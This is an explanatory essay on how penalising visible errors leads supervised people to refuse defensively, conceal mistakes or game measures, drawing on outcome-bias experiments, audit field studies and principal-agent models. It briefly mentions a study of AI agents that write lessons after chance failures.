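# How Punishing Visible Errors Changes the Behaviour of Supervised People and AI Systems

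## Visible errors, penalties and the main distortions

Organisations commonly penalise people for their mistakes, and AI developers do something similar when they score down an answer that a grader has marked as wrong. Mistakes that nobody notices go unpunished, even when they do as much harm as mistakes that end careers. This gives people a reason to change how they work, but the change does not always reduce the number of mistakes. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied the resulting behaviour since at least 1940, and researchers now ask similar questions about AI systems.

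### Two ways of being wrong

A loan officer who decides on applications from small businesses can make two kinds of mistake. She can act when she shouldn't, by approving a loan that the borrower then fails to repay, or fail to act when she should, by refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The bad loan loses the bank the money it lent, while the wrong refusal loses it the interest and may put the applicant out of business.

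The bank usually learns when a loan officer approves a bad loan, but not when he refuses a good one. A default leaves missed payments, a write-off and a file with the officer's signature on it. After a refusal, the only record is a letter. The applicant goes to another lender or gives up, and nobody at the bank finds out whether he would have paid. The bank's records therefore don't distinguish a refusal that prevented a default from one that turned away a good customer.

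The bad loan is a visible error, meaning a fault that an overseer, a client or the public can detect and attribute to someone. The refused good loan is an unseen error, a fault that does harm but that the existing oversight rarely detects. Visibility depends on the oversight as well as on the mistake. The bank would discover some of its wrong refusals if it bought credit records for the people it had refused and checked how they had handled other debts. A failure to act can also be very visible, as when a doctor decides against a scan and the patient returns a year later with a tumour.

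### The chain of oversight

The loan officer is the agent, the person or system whose work somebody oversees. Her branch manager is the supervisor, who checks, corrects or overrules her. The bank's head office oversees the manager, and a regulator oversees the bank. When a loan defaults, head office may ask the manager why he let it through and blame him for a decision he did not make.

A branch manager who is blamed when loans default may not receive matching credit when they perform well. The public administration scholars Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold the managers of public services responsible, but only where the data suggested poor performance, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. The branch manager's own errors also differ in visibility, because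 a default he failed to stop is seen while a good loan he overruled is not.

### Judging decisions by their results

Even a loan officer who makes no mistakes will approve some loans that default. Suppose she lends only to borrowers with an 8 percent chance of defaulting, and the interest makes such loans profitable overall. About eight of every hundred loans will default, although each decision was right. Whether she is penalized for those eight depends on whether her superiors judge the decision or the result. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by its result despite knowing everything the decision maker knew.

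The classic test of outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A result can be good evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A manager who cannot tell how carefully the officer read an applicant's accounts may reasonably take a default as a sign that she read them badly. Results also help in estimating the odds for similar decisions in future. For example, a bank can use a run of defaults among restaurants to estimate the risk of lending to other restaurants. To isolate a bias, the researchers therefore had to give participants all the relevant information the decision maker had and vary only the result.

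In the first of five experiments, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students read both versions, placed well apart in a questionnaire of 15 cases. They rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) and were reminded to evaluate the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Stating the risk also separated the effect of the outcome from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it had been likely all along. When the researchers later asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, one was unsure and seven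 said no, although those seven had rated the failures lower.

Twenty students is a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The survey behind *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, found a similar gap, with averages of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. This gap appeared even though the failure version appears to have stated a lower risk of death (2 percent, compared with 8 percent in the success version), which should have made the decision look better.

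One difference from the older evidence is that most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought results should count, and only 44 said they should not. Many people may therefore judge by results on principle rather than by mistake. Neither the original study nor the replication included a version with no result, so the ratings do not show how much of the gap comes from blame for failure and how much from credit for success.

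Baron and Hershey's third experiment is the closest to the loan officer's situation because it tested rejected options. Participants rated a man who had taken a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave him 15.1 when told that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when told that it would have won. They judged the cautious choice more harshly when they knew it had missed a gain. The experiment used gambles because in medicine the result of a rejected option is usually unknown. A bank, likewise, usually can't know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Outcome bias can therefore count against the officer's approvals, but rarely against her refusals.

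Caution can also mean doing more. Another case concerned a cancer test that could not have changed the treatment, so the right decision was to skip it. In the second experiment, participants rated a physician who skipped the test −1.0 when the patient proved healthy and −9.3 when she proved to have cancer. The fourth experiment found almost no such gap (−10.5 and −11.0), so the evidence that people punish inaction for its results is mixed. In both experiments, though, a physician who ordered the useless test scored above 11 whatever the result, so ordering it protected the physician's reputation.

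In the fifth experiment, which dealt with trust, 111 students each imagined that a fellow student had twice chosen a deck of cards for them both. A red card won them $20 each and a black card won nothing. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the other student choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less willing. Most students did not change their minds, but a supervisor who reacts like those 20 will take decisions away from an agent who was merely unlucky.

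Better information about the decision can weaken the bias. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that advisers could eliminate the bias in judgements of an investment decision's quality by removing doubt about that quality, although people who had received advice had stronger emotional reactions to bad results. In everyday supervision, the usual remedy is to consider what the decision maker knew at the time before giving feedback. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), citing the 1988 study, gives this advice to staff who review cases.

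Researchers have tried a similar remedy on AI agents, software systems that act on their own. Some of these systems write a lesson after each task for later runs to read, and a lesson drawn from bad luck could lead later runs to avoid a sound choice. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 synthetic settings, each with two tools of known reliability. It fixed which tool an earlier run had used and then assigned the result. After a chance failure, the rate at which the models chose the worse tool fell to 7.5 percent when the instruction for writing lessons included three extra sentences about decision quality.

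People can judge agents by results without the agents changing their behaviour in response. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), participants made risky investments for somebody else, either directly or through an algorithm. Outcome bias appeared in both cases. Yet participants' risk-taking and reliance on the algorithm did not change when the other person set rewards and penalties after seeing the result instead of before. This was one laboratory task with less at stake than a career, but it is a reason to look for direct evidence of each distortion described below.

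### Three distortions

The first distortion is overcontrol, in which a supervisor intervenes beyond the point where it improves results. After one embarrassing default, the branch manager starts to review every application himself. He has not met the applicants and has little time for each file, so he begins to overrule approvals that the officer had got right. Some checking would have helped the bank, but the extra checking mainly helps the manager, who can show head office that he was strict.

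The officer may also avoid decisions that could visibly go wrong. Suppose a baker applies for a loan to buy a second oven. She expects him to repay and the bank to profit, but she refuses him because she would be blamed for a default and not for a refusal. This is a defensive decision, in which someone chooses an option they believe is worse for the organisation to protect themselves from blame. Economists model it as a shift in her decision threshold, the level of risk at which she switches from lending to refusing, and have tested the idea on working loan officers. Her refusal would not be defensive if she honestly thought the baker was a poor risk, even if she was mistaken. An outsider who reads the file cannot easily tell the two kinds of refusal apart, which makes this distortion hard to measure.

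The remaining distortions, concealment and gaming, affect what the supervisor learns. Concealment means keeping a known mistake from the supervisor. For example, a loan officer sees that a borrower cannot make his next payment, so she lends him enough to make it and the loan never appears as overdue. Gaming means improving the recorded measure without improving the work it is meant to measure. If the bank ranks officers by the share of their loans that default, she can lower her default rate by making dozens of tiny loans to customers who hardly need them, while her bad loans stay as bad as before.

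### Where the concern came from

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave an early account of such behaviour in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). He argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it trains its officials in strict devotion to rules. In time the officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them in cases that the rule-makers never foresaw. The discipline that generally makes the organisation efficient then makes it fail in those cases.

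His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by joining Byrd's expedition to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship and stayed at a base on land that the United States claimed. The bureau had followed the residence rule in a way that defeated its purpose.

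Merton blamed fear only in part. He wrote that careers built on promotion by seniority and on pensions induce "timidity, conservatism, and technicism", but he gave equal weight to pride in the craft and attachment to established routines. He also described officials who withheld information from a newly elected superior, which led him into errors for which others held him responsible.

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others, and sometimes give up their own discretion even where using it could have earned them credit. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver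 argued that the same motive tends to stall policymaking where politics consists largely of negative messages about opponents.

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, extended the study of blame avoidance to officials and public organisations. In 2011 he distinguished "blame makers" from "blame takers", a distinction that Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) adopt in their study of how officeholders protect themselves. The branch manager is both, because he blames the officer and head office blames him. People can try to avoid blame before or after something goes wrong. Refusing the baker a loan protects the officer from blame for a default that has not happened, while the extra loan to the failing borrower hides trouble that has already begun.

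### Three positions on punishment

Researchers and practitioners disagree about what penalties for visible errors achieve. Some argue that penalties deter errors, because people take more care when they expect to be punished for mistakes. Others argue that penalties lead agents to replace visible mistakes with ones their overseers cannot see. A third view is that penalties deprive an organisation of the reports it learns from, because people stop admitting mistakes when they expect to be punished for doing so.

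## The case for punishing detected errors

The argument that penalties deter errors owes much of its modern form to an American economist. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking a rule as a choice like any other. A person offends, on his account, when the offence is worth more to him than anything else he could do with the same time and resources. Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

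*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is what he gains from it, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the chance of conviction, and *U* is the value he puts on a sum of money. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. Suppose a village official can pocket $100 by billing for gravel that never arrived, and would lose $500 if somebody caught him. At a 4 percent chance of getting caught, his expected penalty is $20 and the theft pays. At 25 percent it is $125 and the theft does not pay. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as burglary, and he did not assume that offenders calculate quickly or know everything.

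If the official is indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of detection deters him as much as doubling the fine. Becker showed that in his model, offenders who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while those who dislike risk respond more to a heavier punishment. People with judicial experience commonly hold that certainty deters more than severity, which in the model is true only of the first group.

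Detection also costs money. Becker added the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the policy with the lowest total. That policy tolerates some offences, because at some point hiring another auditor costs more than the theft it would prevent. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. But judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict, as Becker mentioned.

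### Penalties for results when nobody can see the effort

Unlike theft, most errors at work are unintentional. A loan officer does not choose whether a borrower defaults, but she does choose how carefully to read his accounts. Her effort affects the bank's results, but her manager usually cannot observe it. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Suppose a loan officer can cut the chance of default from 12 percent to 8 percent by reading a borrower's accounts carefully, which takes an evening she values at $40. If each default costs her $1,500 in lost bonus, careful reading saves her $60 on average (4 percent of $1,500), so she does it. If a default costs her only $500, careful reading saves her $20, so she skims the accounts. The larger penalty makes her read carefully even though her manager never learns which defaults came from carelessness. But careful officers still lose an average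 of $120 per loan through bad luck, and the bank may have to pay them more to accept that.

A manager therefore has a reason other than outcome bias to judge by results. He may know that a default was bad luck and still withhold the bonus, because once he excuses bad luck, every officer with a default will claim it. But this argument holds only if reading accounts is the only way to reduce defaults, and officers can also reduce them by refusing good applicants.

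Accountability is another argument for punishment where officials spend public money. Taxpayers and voters can claim a right to know where the money went, and to remove or prosecute anyone who took it, whether or not this deters anybody else. Audits can help them. In Brazil, where a lottery decides which municipalities federal auditors visit, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an audit made later legal action 20 percent more likely. It also found that legal action was more common where auditors had found more corruption, while findings of mere mismanagement made no difference, so police and courts seem to have acted on the more serious findings.

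### Does the threat of an audit reduce losses?

Ordinary records are a poor guide to whether penalties work, because governments may send auditors to places they already suspect, and extra auditors will find more wrongdoing even where there is no more of it. The best studies therefore assign audits at random.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but officials who had stolen money often had to return it in public.

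Olken measured the theft separately from the audits. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost during construction even when nobody steals, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

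In villages without the audit threat, 27.7 percent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. With culverts, retaining walls and other side works included, the figures were 29.1 and 19.9 percent. The result for the wider measure is more reliable. When Olken compared villages only within the groups he had used for the lottery, which effectively discarded 13 of the 50 groups, the estimated effect on the wider measure remained 9 percentage points, but the effect on roads alone shrank to 4.8 points and could have been due to chance.

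The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than the others. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken's fuller estimate, which counts the longer life of a better road, gives a net benefit of about $250 per village, though it depends on assumptions about how fast roads wear out.

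Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. Becker's *p* is the chance of conviction, and an audit does not guarantee a conviction. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but most of the problems were with paperwork, such as oral tenders or missing receipts, and very little could have supported a prosecution. Losing office was a more realistic penalty. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that the audit threat cut missing spending to about 6 percent.

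Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with Brazil's federal audit agency to design a similar but larger experiment using the audit lottery. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later, which raised their annual audit risk from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. The threat reduced the share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points. Corruption fell mostly in purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. It was already rarer in open auctions and did not change there.

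Avis and colleagues tested whether an audit has a lasting effect. Among municipalities drawn in the same lottery, auditors found 7.9 percent fewer corrupt acts in those they had audited in an earlier round than in those they had not. Although a lottery picks the targets, an audit may lead mayors to expect more audits, because they do not know how many lotteries the agency will hold. Some mayors also appear to have learned from their neighbours' audits. Each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption in municipalities with an AM radio station, and with no reduction in those without local media. The 7.9 percent figure is probably an underestimate, because the comparison group included mayors who had heard about nearby audits.

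The researchers attributed 72 percent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. That figure comes from a model with many assumptions, and their simpler comparisons had wide margins of error.

Both Brazilian studies measured corruption by what auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide it better would look like one who had reformed. Olken's study avoids this weakness. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of better hiding. After an audit, the mix of embezzlement, rigged purchasing and inflated invoices did not change, and mayors did not shift spending away from the sectors where auditors usually found corruption. Auditors also did not find less when they returned to the same sectors. The researchers concluded that better hiding was unlikely to be the main explanation, but they could not rule it out.

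### Faults that can be proved

The same increase in audit risk did not improve service at Brazilian health clinics. Where Zamboni and Litschig had raised the risk, patients were no less likely to report that they could not see a doctor or dentist when they needed one, or that the clinic was shut during its stated hours. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that the penalties were too weak and too unlikely. A health worker could at most lose her job, whereas an official who rigged a purchase risked fines and prison. Officials who buy goods must also document every step, but a health worker could dispute a patient's account, and the auditor had no way to settle the matter.

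Audit risk had no effect in the cash transfer programme either, but the researchers found little cheating there to deter. Neighbours can see roughly how much a family earns and how many children it has, so a false claim is risky even without an auditor.

A camera can supply the proof that the clinics lacked. Teachers in 60 informal one-teacher schools in rural India, drawn at random from 120, received a camera that stamped each picture with a date and time they could not alter. Duflo and Hanna describe in *Monitoring Works* how a child photographed the teacher and the other pupils at the start and end of each school day. The teacher's pay depended on the attendance the camera recorded. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report in *Incentives Work* that absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the comparison schools and that children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The test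 scores matter more, because a teacher could have turned up for two photographs and taught nothing in between.

Proof of an error is not enough to change behaviour if nobody acts on it. Zamboni and Litschig describe an Indian scheme in which a nongovernmental organisation recorded whether nurses were at work. Absence fell at first, but the scheme stopped working within eighteen months because its own administrators undermined it.

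Penalties worked in these studies where the recorded fault was closely tied to the harm. A road with too little gravel wears out sooner, and a one-teacher school holds no lessons when the teacher is absent. The people being supervised also had few ways to replace the punished fault with another. Olken announced the audits after each village had settled its design and budget, so officials could not switch to a project that was easier to steal from. Brazilian mayors could not predict which programmes the auditors would examine, so they had no obviously safe programme to steal from instead.

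### Jobs for relatives

Some substitution may still have happened. The Indonesian auditors examined the accounts and inspected the site but did not check whether the workers were related to the people in charge. Olken collected that information in a household survey. About 30 percent of households had somebody in paid work on the road. In villages facing an audit, relatives of village government members were 8 percentage points more likely to have such work than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. Officials who could no longer steal as much may have found jobs for their families instead. Becker had noted in a footnote that the number of offences of one kind depends on the penalties for competing offences.

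A more innocent explanation is that an official who expects an audit wants a sound road and may trust his relatives to work hard. He should also find villagers with many social ties easier to trust, but Olken found no clear increase in their employment under audit. Relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken called this evidence suggestive.

A defender of penalties can reply that total losses still fell. Olken's engineers measured the whole gap between claimed and actual costs, so their figures would have included any theft that had moved from gravel to wages. The figures would not have captured jobs given to relatives, because wages paid for real work are not missing money. But the relatives built the road, and audited roads scored no worse on aspects of workmanship that cost little, such as compactness and grade. The people who lost most were probably the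 villagers who would otherwise have got those jobs. That is unfair to them, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh a saving of roughly 8 percent of the budget.

The reply is weaker when officials can respond by doing less. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) reports that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher chance of an audit requested less money for infrastructure. Ramos took this as a sign that mayors had been serving their campaign contributors. If so, some of the abandoned projects were waste. Others may have been roads or drains that the town needed, and audits don't record projects that nobody applied for. In Chile, audits of public purchasing backfired.

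Officials can also postpone corruption until scrutiny eases. Zamboni and Litschig could not tell whether officials had shifted it to money from other sources or delayed it until the year of extra scrutiny ended. They cite a study of Puerto Rico in which audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67 percent in the short run, but later audits found no lasting difference.

### What would count against deterrence

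If the deterrence view is right, agents should respond to a credible threat before anybody catches them, as the Indonesian officials seem to have done. They should respond more when they have more to lose, which fits the village heads who were close to an election. They should respond very little where nobody can prove the fault, so the failure in the Brazilian clinics is consistent with the view. This limits what penalties can achieve, because many jobs are more like running a clinic than building a gravel road, where faults are easier to prove.

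The view also predicts that total harm will fall, including harm the overseer does not look for. The strongest evidence against it would be a case where an overseer reliably detected and punished a fault, the fault became rarer, and an independent measure showed that total harm had not fallen. A bank could test this by buying credit records for the applicants it had refused and comparing the profit it lost on the good ones with the money it saved on defaults. For tennis umpires under camera review, researchers would have to count balls wrongly called in as well as balls wrongly called out. Among the audit studies here, Olken's road samples come closest to such a measure, and they support deterrence.

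## The case that punishment moves errors out of view

The argument that punishment moves errors out of view starts from choices like those of a loan officer who fears blame for defaults. She can refuse more applicants, and her bank will then record fewer bad loans whether or not her judgement has improved. An Indonesian official who expected an audit, by contrast, could keep out of trouble by stealing less.

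### A model of the loan officer's choice

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each do 1 unit of harm. The bank detects 80 percent of wrong approvals but only 10 percent of wrong refusals. For each error it detects, it imposes a penalty *F* on the officer, measured in the same units as harm. The officer also cares about the harm itself, detected or not.

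For each applicant she estimates *p*, the chance that he would default. If she approves him, she will be wrong with probability *p*, so her expected cost is *p*(1 + 0.8*F*). If she refuses him, she will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and her expected cost is (1 − *p*)(1 + 0.1*F*). Approving costs her less than refusing when

*p* < (1 + 0.1*F*) / (2 + 0.9*F*)

The right-hand side is her decision threshold. With no penalty it is 0.5, which does the least harm when both errors are equally bad. With a penalty of 10 it falls to about 0.18, so she turns away an applicant who has an 80 percent chance of repaying.

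The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with rounded figures.

| Penalty *F* | Threshold | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All errors | Detected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 125 | 125 | 250 | 112 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 72 | 193 | 265 | 77 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 17 | 335 | 351 | 47 |
| Extremely large | 0.11 | 6 | 395 | 401 | 44 |

Even with no penalty, she makes 250 errors because she knows only the risks, not who will repay. A penalty of 10 cuts detected errors from about 112 to 47 but raises actual errors to about 351. If head office looked only at its own records, it would conclude that the penalty had more than halved her errors.

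Small penalties do much less damage. A penalty of 1 reduces detected errors by about a third and raises total errors by only 15. As the penalty grows, the officer's concern for applicants has less effect on her threshold, which approaches the one that minimizes detected errors.

The distortion comes from the gap between the two detection rates. If the bank detected both errors with the same probability *d*, her expected costs would be *p*(1 + *dF*) and (1 − *p*)(1 + *dF*). The factor (1 + *dF*) would cancel, and her threshold would stay at 0.5 however large the penalty was. A bank that rarely caught either error would therefore not distort her choices, though it would not give her much reason to be careful either.

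If a bank cannot catch both kinds of error equally often, it could adjust the penalties instead. In Becker's account of crime, the expected penalty is the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, so the bank could punish each wrong refusal it caught eight times as heavily as a bad loan. That would be hard on the few officers it caught. The bank could also pay the loan officer for each loan that a borrower repays, which requires no information about the people she refused. With a penalty of 10, a bonus of 7 per repaid loan would bring her threshold for lending back to 0.5, and a larger bonus would make her lend too freely.

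These detection rates and penalties are invented, but researchers have looked for the same behaviour among police officers in Los Angeles and bank staff in India.

### When only one side complains

Many public offices have no equivalent of a bank's default records, so they rely on complaints from the people they serve to find errors. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyses what happens when those people want a benefit whether or not they qualify for it. People wrongly refused unemployment pay will complain, but those who wrongly receive it will keep quiet. An official who fears complaints can therefore protect herself by approving claims. The loan officer has the opposite incentive, so punishing visible errors can make people too lenient as well as too cautious.

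In Prendergast's model, an official judges whether a claimant qualifies, and she is right with probability *q*. Her superior can discover the truth by investigating, and she pays a penalty if he finds that she was wrong. Suppose she believes that a claimant does not qualify. If she refuses him, she has made a mistake with probability 1 − *q*. He then complains, and her superior investigates with probability *r*<sub>c</sub>. If she grants the claim against her own judgement, she has probably made a mistake, but nobody complains. Her superior will find it only if he checks a file that nobody has complained about, which he does with probability *r*<sub>n</sub>. She will refuse honestly only if

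(1 − *q*) · *r*<sub>c</sub> ≤ *q* · *r*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose officials are right 70 percent of the time and the superior investigates every complaint. An honest refusal then carries a 30 percent risk of a penalty. To make a dishonest grant equally risky, the superior has to check about 43 percent of the grants. Most of that work would be wasted, because 70 percent of the grants are correct when officials are honest. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the share of files checked, the most efficient rate would be 30 percent, which is too low to keep officials honest.

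Prendergast's solution is for the superior to ignore some valid complaints and check more of the files that nobody complains about. With the numbers above, his formulas imply investigating about 89 percent of complaints and 38 percent of grants. If half of all claimants qualify, investigations rise from 30 to about 32 per 100 claims, while corrected mistakes fall from 19.5 to about 19. But if the superior followed up every complaint and checked only 30 percent of grants, officials would start to approve claims they believed to be false.

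The superior can also make officials wait longer before deciding, so that they have more evidence and less reason to fear a complaint. A more surprising implication is that he should ignore more of the valid complaints about incompetent officials than about competent ones. Incompetent officials are less sure that their refusals are correct, so the same threat of investigation is more likely to make them give in.

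This does not mean that complaints are generally harmful. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that client feedback improves decisions when clients want the same thing as the organisation. For example, a diner who sends back undercooked chicken helps the restaurant's owner. Feedback can do damage when clients want something the organisation should not give them.

The 2003 model also assumes that only the client can complain. Prendergast acknowledges that this is often untrue, since the victim of a crime can complain when the police fail to arrest a suspect. If people on both sides of a decision notice and report mistakes, both kinds of mistake may be about equally likely to be detected, and the official gains little by favouring either side. The model fits best where the people who lose from a mistake do not know about it or are too scattered to organise, such as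 taxpayers who fund an undeserved benefit.

Another assumption is that investigations always reveal the truth, so nobody complains about a correct refusal. In practice, claimants with weak cases may complain, hoping the superior will make a mistake. Complaints would then be less reliable evidence of error, and a superior who ignored some of them might not be doing so to keep his staff honest.

### Electricity prices and the fear of criticism

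In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the economist Clare Leaver tested a related theory on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. When a power company's costs fall, the commission should open a review and lower the company's prices. The review makes the company's accounts public, so outsiders can see whether the commission was right to act. If the commission does nothing, households overpay, but the company has no reason to mention it.

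In Leaver's model, commissioners want to make good decisions but also want outsiders to think they are able. Able commissioners follow their information about the company's costs. Less able ones sometimes leave prices alone even when they believe that costs have fallen, because an unjustified review would expose their poor judgement. They cannot do this every time, because then only able commissioners would open reviews, so opening one would prove ability and the less able would want to open them too. The bias disappears if outsiders learn about every mistake or about none, which matches the result for equal detection in the loan officer's case.

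To test the theory, Leaver compared commissions whose members served terms of different lengths. She reasoned that commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about what future employers will think, so they should be more willing to open reviews when costs fall. Under the rival theory that companies buy favours from regulators, longer terms should make commissioners less willing to open these reviews, because both sides have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

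The data supported her theory. Where operating expenses were lowest, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely in a given year under a six-year term than under a five-year one. Where expenses were highest, the longer term made no difference. Each extra year was also associated with prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Term length is only an indirect measure of how much commissioners fear criticism, but these results are hard to explain if fear of public mistakes simply makes regulators do their jobs better.

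### Attention moves towards what the overseer measures

Penalties can also increase unseen errors by changing how people spend their time. Imagine that the loan officer spends her mornings reading accounts, which helps her spot bad risks. In the afternoons she visits small firms with messy paperwork and finds that some are good risks. If the bank punishes defaults more heavily, she has a reason to read accounts all day. She will then refuse more good firms, and she will do so in good faith rather than defensively, because she has not visited them and thinks they are poor risks.

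Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed this problem for jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks and not others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not creative thinking, and teachers have limited time for both. For a teacher who is indifferent to risk, their formula for the best reward reduces to

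*α* = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *k* · *B*<sub>2</sub>

Here *α* is the reward for an extra hour of work on basic skills, *B*<sub>1</sub> is what that hour is worth to the school, and *B*<sub>2</sub> is what an hour on untested skills is worth. *k* is the number of hours of teaching untested skills that the extra hour displaces.

If an hour on basic skills is worth $30 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth $50 an hour, the best reward for that hour is $5. If the other teaching is worth $70 an hour, the best reward is −$5, and the school should discourage extra work on basic skills, even though it is useful. If time spent on basic skills instead makes the other teaching easier for the teacher, the best reward is more than $30. How much harm a penalty for visible errors does therefore depends on whether preventing them competes with other work.

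In an extreme case, the best contract has no incentives. Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to work carefully, but can measure only the delay. The builder finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring. If the contract fines him for delay, only the hours he spends on speed save him money, so he puts all his effort into speed. If careless work would make the renovation worthless, the homeowner is better off paying a fixed price with no fine for delay. The builder will then work for as long as he is willing to without an incentive, and he has no reason to resist her instructions about how to divide his time.

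This conclusion holds only if the builder does a reasonable amount of work without an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered it as one explanation for why penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but rare in home remodelling. They mentioned another possible explanation: homeowners often change their plans, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

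Holmström's Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes two ways an employer can encourage work that is hard to measure. The employer can reward that work using whatever poor measure is available, or weaken the incentives for competing work. When an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, and both tasks matter, the incentives for them have to be equally strong. This resembles the need for equal detection in the threshold model. But if the measure of one task is mostly noise, strong incentives make the employee's pay depend largely on chance, so the employer has to keep both incentives weak.

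Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo to show what can go wrong. The bank measured its branch managers' performance daily and set demanding sales targets. Missing a target was a visible failure, and some managers avoided it by opening accounts for customers without telling them. These accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. The managers wanted to earn bonuses as well as avoid blame, so the case shows the danger of strong incentives generally rather than of punishment alone.

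Employers can sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers can benefit from giving one employee strong incentives and the tasks that are easy to measure, and another employee weak incentives and the tasks that are hard to measure. The bank could have one officer read accounts and another visit firms. But it could not split the decision to lend this way, and a factory cannot ask one worker to be fast and another to be careful with the same piece of work.

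### Harder work and unequal harm

The threshold model leaves out the extra care that people may take when they expect a penalty. Without a penalty, the officer's expected loss from harm averages 0.25 units per case. A penalty of 10 raises her expected loss, from harm and penalties together, to about 0.82 units, so she has more than three times as much reason to find out whether an applicant will repay. If she could settle some cases for certain by investigating them, both kinds of error would fall.

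In the example, though, she would have to settle about 29 percent of all cases before the total number of errors fell back to 250. That may be realistic if she has been skimming accounts that would answer the question, but not if she already reads them carefully and the remaining risk depends on next year's weather. Penalties should therefore work best where agents have been careless and better information is easy to get. Heavier penalties will mainly change which mistakes agents make if they already know most of what they can find out.

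The model also treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is often wrong. An inspector who passes a dangerous lift may kill somebody, while one who closes a safe lift makes people use the stairs. The more harm a wrong approval does, the more cautious the inspector ought to be. If it does *h* times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is 1/(1 + *h*), and an inspector who takes that harm into account will approve when

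*p* < (1 + 0.1*F*) / (1 + *h* + 0.9*F*)

When *h* is 8, both thresholds are one in nine, whatever the penalty. Wrong approvals are eight times as harmful as wrong closures, and the overseer is eight times as likely to detect them, so the penalty does not distort the inspector's choices. When *h* is 20, a penalty of 10 makes her slightly too lenient, because wrong approvals are 20 times as harmful but the overseer is still only eight times as likely to detect them. If she cared only about penalties, the threat of punishment would be worth having, because it would be her only reason for caution.

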